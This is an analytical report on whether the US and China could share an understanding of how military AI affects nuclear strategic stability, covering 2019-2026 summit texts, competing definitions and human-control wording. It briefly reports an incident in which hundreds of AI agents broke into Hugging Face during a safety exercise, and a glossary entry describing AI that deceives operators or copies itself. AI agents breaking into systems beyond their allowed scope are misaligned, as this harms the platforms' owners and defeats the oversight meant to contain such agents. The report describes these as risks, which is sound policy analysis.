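# Shared US-China understanding of how AI-enabled military transformation would change strategic stability

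## What a shared understanding would be, and what the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and are building artificial intelligence into their armed forces. The uses range from software that searches satellite images for missile launchers to programs that recommend actions to commanders. Some of these uses could change the nuclear balance between the two countries or the course of a confrontation over Taiwan. The two governments have no shared understanding of which uses are coming or what effects each would have. Researchers and former officials from both countries have discussed the problem unofficially since 2019, and their presidents have touched on it at summits since 2023.

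*Shared understanding* here means an account of likely military AI applications and their effects that both governments accept as accurate, whatever policy each draws from it. A military AI application is a military use of AI defined narrowly enough to forecast. For example, the account might include the forecast that, within a given number of years, software combining satellite, radar and signals data will let one side follow the other's truck-mounted missiles for hours instead of minutes. The owner of the missiles would then have to assume that a first strike could destroy most of them. Washington and Beijing could agree on this forecast and the reasoning that follows from it, while Washington still builds the software and Beijing builds more missiles.

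A treaty goes much further, because it binds its parties to limits and usually lets each check the other's compliance. War on the Rocks (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that the great powers will negotiate one for AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and there is little interest in new agreements of that kind. AI is a general-purpose technology, so cheating would be hard to detect. Governments that do not yet know what AI will do for them militarily are also reluctant to accept constraints on it. That uncertainty is, however, a reason to want a shared understanding.

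A code of conduct sets out how armed forces ought to behave. The United States launched one in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, without China's support. Two governments can agree on a code without agreeing on what the technology does, or the reverse. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, and a planner who assumes the worst about those intentions can still accept a description of what a sensor network can find.

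### The nuclear terms, and why beliefs matter

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. It can erode if an attacker gets better at tracking launchers. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and an attacker can destroy 90. The ten that survive are probably enough to deter the attack. If better tracking lets the attacker destroy 98, two survive, and missile defences might stop their missiles.

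Surviving launchers are useless without an order to fire. Nuclear command, control and communications (*NC3*) covers the sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. An attacker who disables the sensors or cuts the links can weaken retaliation without destroying any missiles.

*Crisis stability* is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. A government that expects only two of its 100 launchers to survive an attack has a reason to fire early, and its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. *Arms-race stability* is the absence of pressure to build more or better weapons in response to the other side. In peacetime, the same government would want 500 launchers so that more would survive. *Strategic stability* in the narrow sense combines the two, so that neither side has much incentive to strike first with nuclear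 weapons or to race for more. Chinese officials also use the phrase to describe the state of the whole US-China relationship.

All these pressures come from what each side believes, and those beliefs can be wrong. If Chinese planners overrate American tracking software, they will buy missiles and adopt faster launch procedures to counter a capability that does not exist. If American planners do not know how Beijing sees the software, they will probably read the new missiles as a sign of aggression. A joint account of what such software can do would reduce both errors, even between governments that dislike each other and intend to keep competing. This is the main reason to want a shared understanding without a treaty, a code of conduct or trust.

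An accurate shared understanding may be a frightening one. If both sides came to agree that AI would soon expose most mobile launchers, that agreement would give the weaker side good reason to build more of them. This weakens the hope that talking will calm both sides. It does less to weaken the case that accurate beliefs lead to better decisions, since a government that has correctly foreseen the other's build-up is at least less likely to mistake it for preparation to attack. Neither military wants to reveal how well its systems perform or where they fail, so a shared account would probably be limited to classes of application and leave out the performance of particular systems.

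A shared understanding also differs from a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary, non-binding step, such as a hotline or a notification, that makes misreading less likely. The standard example is the American-Soviet hotline of 1963. According to War on the Rocks, Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from miscalculating. A hotline lets one government ask the other what a move means after it has happened, but it works better if the two have already worked out which moves would cause alarm.

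### The record from 2019 to May 2026

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. *Track 1* talks are between officials, *Track 1.5* talks include both officials and outside experts, and *Track 2* talks include only outside experts.

Track 2 talks on military AI began more than four years before the two governments held their own talks on AI. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. Nothing the participants agree on commits either government.

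The official record begins in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The delegations issued no joint statement, and the two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

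After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, their governments announced that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only specific commitment on AI and nuclear weapons that the two governments have put in writing. They also said that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. The commitment on human control is politically useful but quite narrow. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't define control or specify how far AI may shape the warnings and recommendations on which a human decides. Neither government described a way to check compliance.

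On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, for the first time since returning to office. They mostly discussed trade. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among several fields with prospects for cooperation, but neither side announced a commitment on the military use of AI.

In May 2026, Trump went to Beijing, and he and Xi agreed to build what the Chinese side calls a constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability. According to the official Chinese readout of their September summit, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi described this as a relationship in which cooperation comes first, competition has limits, the two sides can control their differences, and peace can be expected. Although "strategic stability" sounds like a nuclear term, his description does not refer to second strikes or incentives to attack.

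### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The September 2026 summit produced more text on AI than any earlier meeting, and economic officials brought the subject to it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part of that day in one sentence. War on the Rocks reports that the American side proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents, and that Bessent presented it as a move from opacity towards transparency between the two leading AI powers.

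Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House published its account of the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table shows the passages War on the Rocks quotes from the American readout next to the Chinese text in Li and Yan.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | Artificial intelligence |
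| Talks | The two countries agreed to establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Xi said that the two sides "can continue" their AI dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Exchange of views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange on risks and benefits; joint prevention of misuse and abuse |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Absent |
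| Human control | Absent from the quoted passages | Xi said that humans must keep control of AI technology |
| Next step | A further exchange by November 2026 | No date |
| Military or nuclear use of AI | Absent from the quoted passages | Absent |

The Chinese text's sentences on AI report what Xi told Trump and do not record a joint decision. In the same readout, Trump replies that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue and cooperate more. The September wording on human control is therefore a Chinese position that Trump, in this account, did not contradict. War on the Rocks links this wording to the 2024 commitment, and the two are similar, but the 2024 sentence covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2026 sentence covers AI technology in general. A rule that broad gives military planners very little to apply.

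Xi also said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. This reads as a complaint about the American export controls on advanced chips. The American passages contain nothing similar.

Beijing may have left the incident channel out of its readout because it regarded the channel as unfinished, as too minor for a leaders' readout, or as an American idea that it had not fully accepted. It did publicly acknowledge the talks themselves. A Chinese statement of 26 September called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and two days later Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing endorsed them. The two sides still differ on vocabulary. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to say "super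 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese readout uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI throughout.

The channel would also not focus on military AI applications. The experts whom VOA interviewed mostly had in mind accidents with commercial systems, such as an autonomous agent breaking into websites in the other country. That concern followed a July incident in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, however, thought that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command and control.

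### November 2026: Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. As The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in control of the technology. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. The meeting between Trump and Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen would advance this work.

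They met there on 19 November for about an hour. The Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), has one sentence from Xi on AI, which says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Military use does not come up. Trump's part of the readout names "super intelligence" as a field for cooperation, alongside agriculture and energy, so Chinese officials are willing to print the American term when reporting an American's remarks. Both leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship of strategic stability. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry gave neither details nor a timeline.

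The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If that report is accurate, it goes well beyond what the two sides agreed in 2024, from nuclear use to military decisions of every kind. But in the same interview he also said that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that both sides agreed on human involvement before any "major military operation". Limiting the rule to major operations would exclude a drone choosing a target or a ship's automatic defences against missiles, both of which a rule for all military decisions would cover. The narrower rule would also require little that the two armed forces do not presumably do already.

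The evidence for the agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement released after the talks. The Chinese sentence about AI under human control is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. Trump's descriptions were vaguer. At the White House on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails", and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail on their content or timing. When NBC asked what he meant by guardrails on a minimal basis, he said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. Until one of the governments publishes a text, it seems safest to treat the November agreement as an American official's oral summary of a conversation, and the 2024 sentence as the standing commitment.

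It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. VOA had expected it around or during the APEC summit, but neither the Chinese readout nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a separate session of AI delegates. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. The incident channel looks less settled in The Straits Times than in Bessent's speech. The newspaper reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, and that its scope and operation were still unclear.

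The published names include no defence official on either side. Yang and Wang list Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming for China, but end the list with "and others", so a general may have been present. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In any future exchange, treasury and trade officials can compare notes on testing commercial models, but they are poorly placed to discuss how well software tracks missile launchers, and neither military is likely to allow them to discuss it.

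### No joint assessment of effects

In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also approved a separate short declaration that addresses nuclear weapons, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeats the old formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The first half of that formula is a kind of shared understanding, because it is a judgement about effects that rivals accept while keeping their arsenals. The declaration does not mention AI. It is also uncertain whether the dialogue will lead to negotiations. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a Chinese state press article, calls trilateral negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage because China's arsenal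 is so much smaller than the other two.

The 2024 sentence is the only place where the texts address AI and nuclear issues together. The rest commit the two governments to talk or to set up ways of talking. No text lists the military AI applications that either side expects, or gives a joint estimate of how AI would affect NC3, the survival of launchers or the pressure to strike first.

In a 2021 position paper quoted by War on the Rocks, the Chinese government warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, escalate conflicts and damage the global strategic balance. Many American analysts would agree, but the paper does not specify which applications would do the damage or how, and the two militaries could disagree on those points. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios are still lacking for how an AI error could start,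 escalate or prolong a war. He called working these out homework to do "before paying a terrible price".

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA before the Shenzhen summit that the realistic goal for the official talks was for each country to begin explaining how it sees the risks of advanced AI. Neither government has published anything that shows the officials responsible for military applications doing this.

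## Agreeing on the words: strategic stability, AI and human control

American and Chinese officials need to agree on what "strategic stability" means before they can work out how AI would affect it. They currently don't, and specialists within each country also disagree. Chinese specialists have different views of what strategic stability is, and American specialists are divided over whether the United States should want it with China.

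### Two Chinese schools

Li Bin, a nuclear arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, describes two schools of Chinese thought in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. The holistic school treats strategic stability as the stability of the whole relationship between states. Its members see nuclear weapons as one factor among many and think it is a mistake to discuss them alone. Li names Men Honghua of Tongji University as the school's representative and says it has wide influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners.

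The reductionist school uses the narrow sense of stability, which covers only the incentives to strike first or engage in an arms race. Li counts himself in this school, along with other technical experts and military scholars such as Lu Yin. They have less academic influence but often attend the nuclear dialogues with Americans. An American who has spent years in those dialogues may therefore think that Beijing understands stability much as American arms controllers do, but the Chinese diplomats who draft summit texts are more likely to favor the broader sense.

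The schools can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Suppose the two countries are in a bitter dispute over computer chips, but neither can find the other's missiles. A reductionist would call this strategically stable and a holist would not. Now suppose that trade is booming and the presidents get on well, but American software has quietly made most Chinese launchers findable. A holist might be content, but a reductionist would be alarmed because the software will still work after relations worsen.

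Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official for nuclear and missile defence policy, thinks people exaggerate the contrast between a broad Chinese view of strategic stability and a narrow American one. In his essay for Kim's *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2021), a volume of paired American and Chinese essays, he writes that the United States also has a broad view, about the risks of war in a changing international system, but that American experts don't usually call it strategic stability. If he is right, the gap is partly a difference in labels, and an American official could discuss Taiwan or trade under another heading with a Chinese counterpart who takes the broad view.

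Agreeing on the narrow definition would still leave a dispute about facts. Li and Roberts both accept that definition. Li thinks the growth of China's arsenal generally helps stability because it secures China's ability to retaliate. Roberts reports an American view that the relationship used to be stable and is becoming less so because of China's actions, including a possible move to launching on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before the warheads land). This disagreement is about causes and effects, so evidence can at least narrow it.

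### Is American vulnerability a fact or a choice?

Under the narrow definition, neither side can gain from striking first, so each must be able to retaliate without the other being able to prevent it. Specialists call this condition *mutual vulnerability*. Many Americans reject this implication of the definition.

Li describes two American schools of thought. One holds that China's ability to retaliate is "a fact of life" that the United States has to plan around. The other holds that the United States cannot accept vulnerability to China and can reduce it through *damage limitation*, which means destroying missiles before launch or intercepting them afterwards. Chinese researchers who have studied China's retaliatory capability concluded that it is limited, which gives the second school some reason to think damage limitation is feasible.

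The second school also relies on the *stability-instability paradox*. If both governments are sure that neither would use nuclear weapons first, a conventional war looks less likely to end in nuclear catastrophe. A government with strong conventional forces near its own coast may then feel freer to use them. In his essay for Kim, Li cites the American worry that nuclear stability between Washington and Beijing could undermine conventional stability between Beijing and Tokyo. The same worry applies to Taiwan. On this view, an American president who publicly accepted vulnerability would weaken the protection of American allies.

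The paradox gives Washington more reason to avoid announcing its vulnerability than to doubt that the vulnerability is real. Chinese planners know how many missiles they have. If they are already confident that enough would survive, American silence won't make them more cautious about Taiwan. If they are unsure, an American refusal to concede the point may deter them a little. But the refusal also has a drawback, because a government that fears for its deterrent will build more launchers and may put them on faster alert, which would make any conventional war over Taiwan more dangerous for the allies Washington wants to protect.

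Li sees a contradiction in Washington asking to discuss strategic stability while it builds Golden Dome, a planned missile defence of the American homeland. One explanation he offers is that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues tend to favour strategic stability but cannot stop the officials who decide what to build. Roberts gives a more reassuring account, that American defences were meant for states such as North Korea and would not remove China's ability to retaliate, but his essay dates from 2021. The Chinese analyst Guo Xiaobing, whom Li cites, says that Golden Dome is the first strategic missile defence that Washington has openly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors.

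This affects how to word the findings in a shared account of AI. Americans who regard vulnerability as a fact will probably think software that finds mobile missile launchers is dangerous or a waste of money, while those who regard vulnerability as a choice will want more of the software. So Washington is unlikely to endorse the sentence "AI tracking undermines strategic stability", which some officials would read as a request to cancel the programme. It could more easily endorse a statement that AI tracking would reduce the number of launchers China could count on after a first strike, and that China would probably build more in response. Neither government has to concede anything about vulnerability to accept that. Chinese participants may find such wording evasive, though, because Li and others regard an American admission of mutual vulnerability as central to the whole subject.

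### What the presidents agreed to in May 2026

Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in detail after Trump and Xi endorsed it at their Beijing summit. *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, an edition of Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on the Chinese official press, reprints his explanation. Wang named the four elements that Xi would repeat in September, from cooperation to the expectation of peace. He said the expectation of peace requires both sides to abide by the three joint communiqués on which their diplomatic relations rest, and to respect each other's political systems, core interests and right to development. A *People's Daily* commentary put Taiwan under the same heading and told Washington to handle it with the utmost caution.

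Wang's explanation follows the holistic school. By his definition, an American arms sale to Taiwan damages strategic stability directly, whereas by the narrow definition it does so only if it changes anyone's incentive to use nuclear weapons or build more of them. According to the newsletter, Chinese scholars argue that strategic stability must now include economics, technology and supply chains as well as nuclear and military matters.

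Washington does not seem to have published a comparable explanation. American specialists tend to use the phrase in its nuclear sense. For example, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote shortly before the summit that Trump had rightly called for arms control talks with China and Russia to uphold strategic stability. The newsletter quotes Trump as saying he would like Taiwan to stay the way it is, and reads the Chinese commentaries as implying that the United States must not want to preserve the divided status quo. Both governments can therefore claim to honour the May phrase while wanting opposite outcomes for Taiwan.

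Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability*, are more hopeful. They trace the phrase "strategic stability" from its origin among nuclear powers to its wider use, and call the May agreement the first substantive consensus between the two governments on the overall nature of their relationship. They have a point, because the phrase lets officials meet under a heading that both presidents have approved, but the two governments have agreed only on the wording. An American official who proposes a session on AI and strategic stability may come prepared to discuss missile warning and meet a Chinese delegation instructed to discuss export controls and Taiwan. Each delegation could easily conclude that the other was avoiding the subject.

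### Which definition to use for AI

The broad definition is defensible because Beijing already uses it and because political relations affect whether a weapon alarms anyone. France could destroy several American cities with its nuclear weapons, but this does not worry Washington because the two countries are allies.

A shared account of AI has to be finite and checkable. Under the broad definition, though, almost any use of AI affects stability through trade, propaganda or jobs, and it is hard to say what evidence would show that a "relationship" had become less stable. A dispute over any issue could also stop the talks. For this reason, many contributors to Kim recommended separating the strategic stability agenda from other bilateral issues.

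A definition can also be too narrow. If the talks covered only the use of AI inside nuclear forces, they would leave out software that finds launchers, cyberattacks on command networks, and conventional missiles that can reach nuclear bases. Li's school avoids this problem. It asks only about incentives to strike or to race, but its members study how missile defence, cyberattacks, conflict in space and AI could change them. In his 2021 essay, Li lists AI-enhanced image recognition among the technologies that threaten China's mobile missiles. This seems the best definition for talks on AI, and under it the account would include any military AI application, whoever operates it, that changes the incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them.

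The draft agenda is an early sign of whether the delegations have adopted some other definition. If it includes chip controls, Taiwan and tariffs, the delegations are using the broad sense. Li says that the agendas of nuclear dialogues involving Chinese experts often include general topics, and suspects the holistic school's influence. If the agenda includes only the authority to launch, the definition has become too narrow.

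A government can also refuse to discuss strategic stability at all. American and Chinese experts met from 1998 to 2016 at a series of arms control conferences organized from Monterey, California. According to Li, the Bush administration asked in 2001 to drop strategic stability from the agenda, which left topics such as non-proliferation. He takes this as a sign of American ambivalence. Roberts makes the opposite complaint, that every American president since the Cold War has sought to improve the strategic military relationship and that Beijing has rebuffed each one and relied on unofficial channels. Both accounts may be correct, since Li mostly describes meetings of scientists and scholars, while Roberts is talking about governments.

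Organisers could test a draft agenda by asking one delegate from each country whether each item would raise or lower the incentive to strike or to build more weapons. They could then move any item for which neither delegate has an answer to a different meeting.

### Two glossaries

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began its work on AI vocabulary by having each team write its own glossary, so that each side would know precisely what the other means. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms on 15 March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. The American experts took definitions from government publications where they could, but warn that none of the entries is official. The Chinese experts published their glossary separately. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026)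 reports that the dialogue has held 14 rounds and that each side has issued three reports on terminology.

Parallel glossaries avoid compromise wording that each side interprets differently. But when two entries conflict, nobody has to resolve the difference. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the two sides had not finalised a common glossary.

The table compares four of the American entries with the way Chinese scholars and officials use the same terms outside the glossaries.

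| Term | American entry in Brookings | Chinese usage |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic stability | A temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other | Li Bin: low incentives to launch nuclear attacks or race for arms. Wang Yi: cooperation, limited competition, manageable differences, expectation of peace |
| Human control | "Meaningful human control": operators decide consciously and with enough information to judge lawfulness; the weapon is tested and its operators trained | Qi Haotian, summarising Beijing's position: military AI should stay "under human control" |
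| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making and output | Qi: military AI should be "safe, reliable, controllable" |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or replicates itself | Qi: also a battlefield that moves too fast for its commanders |

The American entry on strategic stability adds a third definition to the two Chinese ones. It covers any use of military force, so an incentive to invade Taiwan with conventional forces would count as instability. The definition therefore includes the worry behind the stability-instability paradox, whether or not the compilers meant it to. The entry leaves out arms racing, and the word "rational" seems to exclude accidents, which are among the things Chinese scholars fear most from AI. An American using this entry in a meeting with Li's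 school would find that the two sides agreed on less than they expected.

The two uses of "loss of control" could cause practical trouble. The American glossary's entry is about a machine that has escaped its operators' control. Qi, a security scholar at Peking University, also uses the term for a battle in which every system works as designed but the fighting moves too fast for the people in charge. The American glossary covers some of this in a separate entry for an out-of-control military crisis. If the two governments set up a channel for "loss of control" incidents without agreeing on what the term covers, one might call about an event that the other didn't think belonged there.

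The American glossary uses a Pentagon definition of "AI": the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. The Trump administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) is harder to work with, because researchers normally use it for systems far more capable than people. A program that distinguishes missiles from flocks of birds on radar is AI by the Pentagon's definition but isn't superintelligent in the researchers' sense, so a lawyer could argue that a rule about SI doesn't apply to it. Negotiators could avoid the problem by listing the applications they mean.

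### Control, judgment and the Pentagon's directive

Modern Diplomacy also says that the term "meaningful human control" is absent from American terminology. The glossary does include an American use of the term, but it comes from a primer by two analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The nearest official American wording is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

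The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that a person can override still counts as autonomous. According to Qi's essay in Xiao and colleagues, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The rule covers weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to software that only ranks targets for a person to approve.

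A commander can exercise judgment well before a weapon strikes, whereas control suggests being able to intervene later. Suppose an officer studies a 20-kilometre square, finds no civilians there, and sends in a drone to hunt for enemy radars for two hours. The drone chooses which radar to attack, and nobody can recall the drone. The officer has arguably exercised appropriate judgment, but whether the drone was under human control depends on whether control includes being able to stop it. The Chinese phrase doesn't specify whether it does, and the American word "appropriate" leaves that decision to the Pentagon.

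American practice is also changing. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets, which Bloomberg News reviewed in a report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts are compatible, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future. But "critical" is as open to interpretation as "major", the word Bessent used for the operations covered by the November understanding.

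The directive may be about to change. In June 2026 Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it calls for faster adoption and for systems that are reliable and controllable. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* (Formosa Deportiva), a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, adds that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for updating the existing definitions, because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Chinese official who wants to hold Washington to the directive should first check which version is in force.

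### China's position paper and the A Coruña summit

China's 2021 *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* sets out principles for all countries, whereas the directive specifies the reviews that American weapons developers have to pass. The paper calls on major powers in particular to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI, and Beijing has also called for widely accepted rules under the United Nations. Qi considers the Chinese and American positions "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit". He is probably right about the ethics, but the similarity doesn't help a planner much. The directive's real counterpart would be the internal rules by which the Chinese military approves an autonomous weapon. A Chinese delegation that outlined those rules would add more to a shared understanding than another statement of principle would.

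In February 2026, delegates from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible military AI. Thirty-five countries signed its declaration, but the United States and China did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the official Chinese readout. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, called for "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and said weapon systems should always remain under human control. He also said China would keep building AI into its forces but would not enter an AI arms race.

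The readout, as reported by Geopolitechs, does not include China's reasons for declining to sign. The reasons in circulation come from Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*. He writes that China found "responsible use" too vague, feared that the declaration would lock in the lead of countries that started early, and wanted room for its own research and deployment. By his account, the United States did not want to be slowed down by rules or to write them with countries such as China. He adds that both governments doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

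This is a Chinese journalist's interpretation of two governments, and it is least reliable on American motives. Jin says that Washington was avoiding binding rules, which is hard to reconcile with his later claim that both governments thought the declaration had too little binding force to be worth signing. His complaint about vagueness is fair, but it applies equally to the phrase "under human control".

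### Four tests of the 2024 principle

The United States had committed to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons before it agreed on this with China in 2024. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review declared that humans must take part in all critical decisions on nuclear use, as The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) explained before the two leaders agreed. Beijing had little to gain in a negotiation from joining a pledge that Washington had already made on its own.

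Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to define meaningful human control together, warning that they could otherwise use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He and Melanie Sisson published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which The Straits Times summarised in September 2026 in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Four cases show how much the 2024 wording leaves open.

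The easiest case is a nuclear launch ordered by software without any human decision, which plainly violates the principle. A harder case is a leader who, fearing a surprise attack, switches on a system that will fire automatically if the capital is destroyed. A human made that decision, but perhaps days before the launch and without knowing the circumstances. This would probably not be meaningful human control under the American glossary's definition, because the decision was not informed. The 2024 wording leaves unclear whether it would count as human control.

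Next, suppose that software only recommends a launch. It tells the president that an attack is under way and ranks immediate retaliation first among three responses. The president has six minutes and approves it. A human made the decision, so the two governments could say that they had kept their word. But the president's control over the decision depends on whether he could question the recommendation and whether waiting was one of the three options. People also tend to defer to machines, which would weaken his control further. Under the 2024 sentence, his decision would count the same as that of a president who had an hour and several advisers who disagreed.

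An early-warning system acts before anyone decides whether to use weapons. A classifier in such a system might label the heat signature of a satellite launch as five incoming missiles. The principle does not apply to the classifier, because it doesn't decide to use weapons, yet a leader who believes the label could order a launch in response without violating the principle. Qi writes more generally that AI at the strategic level is more than a matter of "controlling the button", because militaries embed it at many points in large systems of people and machines.

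The last case begins with a conventional strike. During a war over Taiwan, American software picks out a Chinese missile base, and an officer approves an attack on it. The base also holds nuclear missiles, which can be hard to tell apart from conventional ones. Chinese leaders lose part of their nuclear deterrent and have to decide whether to use the rest. The 2024 principle does not cover the American strike, because the weapon was conventional. It covers the Chinese response, but a human would make that decision, so both governments could obey the principle at every step of a war that turns nuclear. Bessent's version of the November understanding would require a person to approve the operation as a whole, but not necessarily the choice of that base.

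Proposals by Sisson and Jiang would close part of this gap. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang proposes banning AI from attacking those systems autonomously. As The Straits Times reports them, neither proposal covers a human aiming a conventional missile at the wrong base on a computer's advice.

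Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University offers a method that would cover all four cases. In his essay for Xiao and colleagues, he argues that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic, and that the two sides should instead break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for the risks in each. CNAS likewise wants to move the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level. American and Chinese officers could go through the same list of steps and mark whether a person must act, can veto, or only watches at each one. They would then see where they mean different things by "human control".

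## Forecasting which military AI applications each side will field

American and Chinese officers could go through the steps of a nuclear crisis together and still misunderstand each other, because they may have different AI systems in mind at each step. A joint forecast would give them a shared list of the military AI applications each country is likely to field, with dates and probabilities, before anyone debates how these would affect stability.

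Forecasts of which military AI applications each side will field draw on four kinds of evidence. Combat use is the best evidence, because it shows that a system exists and that armed forces rely on it. Official statements are weaker, because officials choose what to reveal and tend to praise their own programmes. Procurement records show that a unit wanted a product, but the supplier may have failed to build it. Doctrine shows only what a military hopes to do. The American record has included evidence from a large war since February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, while the Chinese record still consists mainly of tenders, parades and doctrine. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it would have little combat evidence even if its software were very good.

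### Two visions of transformation

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanization supplies modern machinery, informatization connects it through networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI. They expect this to lead to a form of war they call *intelligentized warfare*. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) dates Beijing's official endorsement of the third phase to 2020. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have a doctrine that aims to paralyse an opponent by striking the points that hold its forces together, such as sensors, communication networks and command systems. The PLA wants to use AI to find the weak points.

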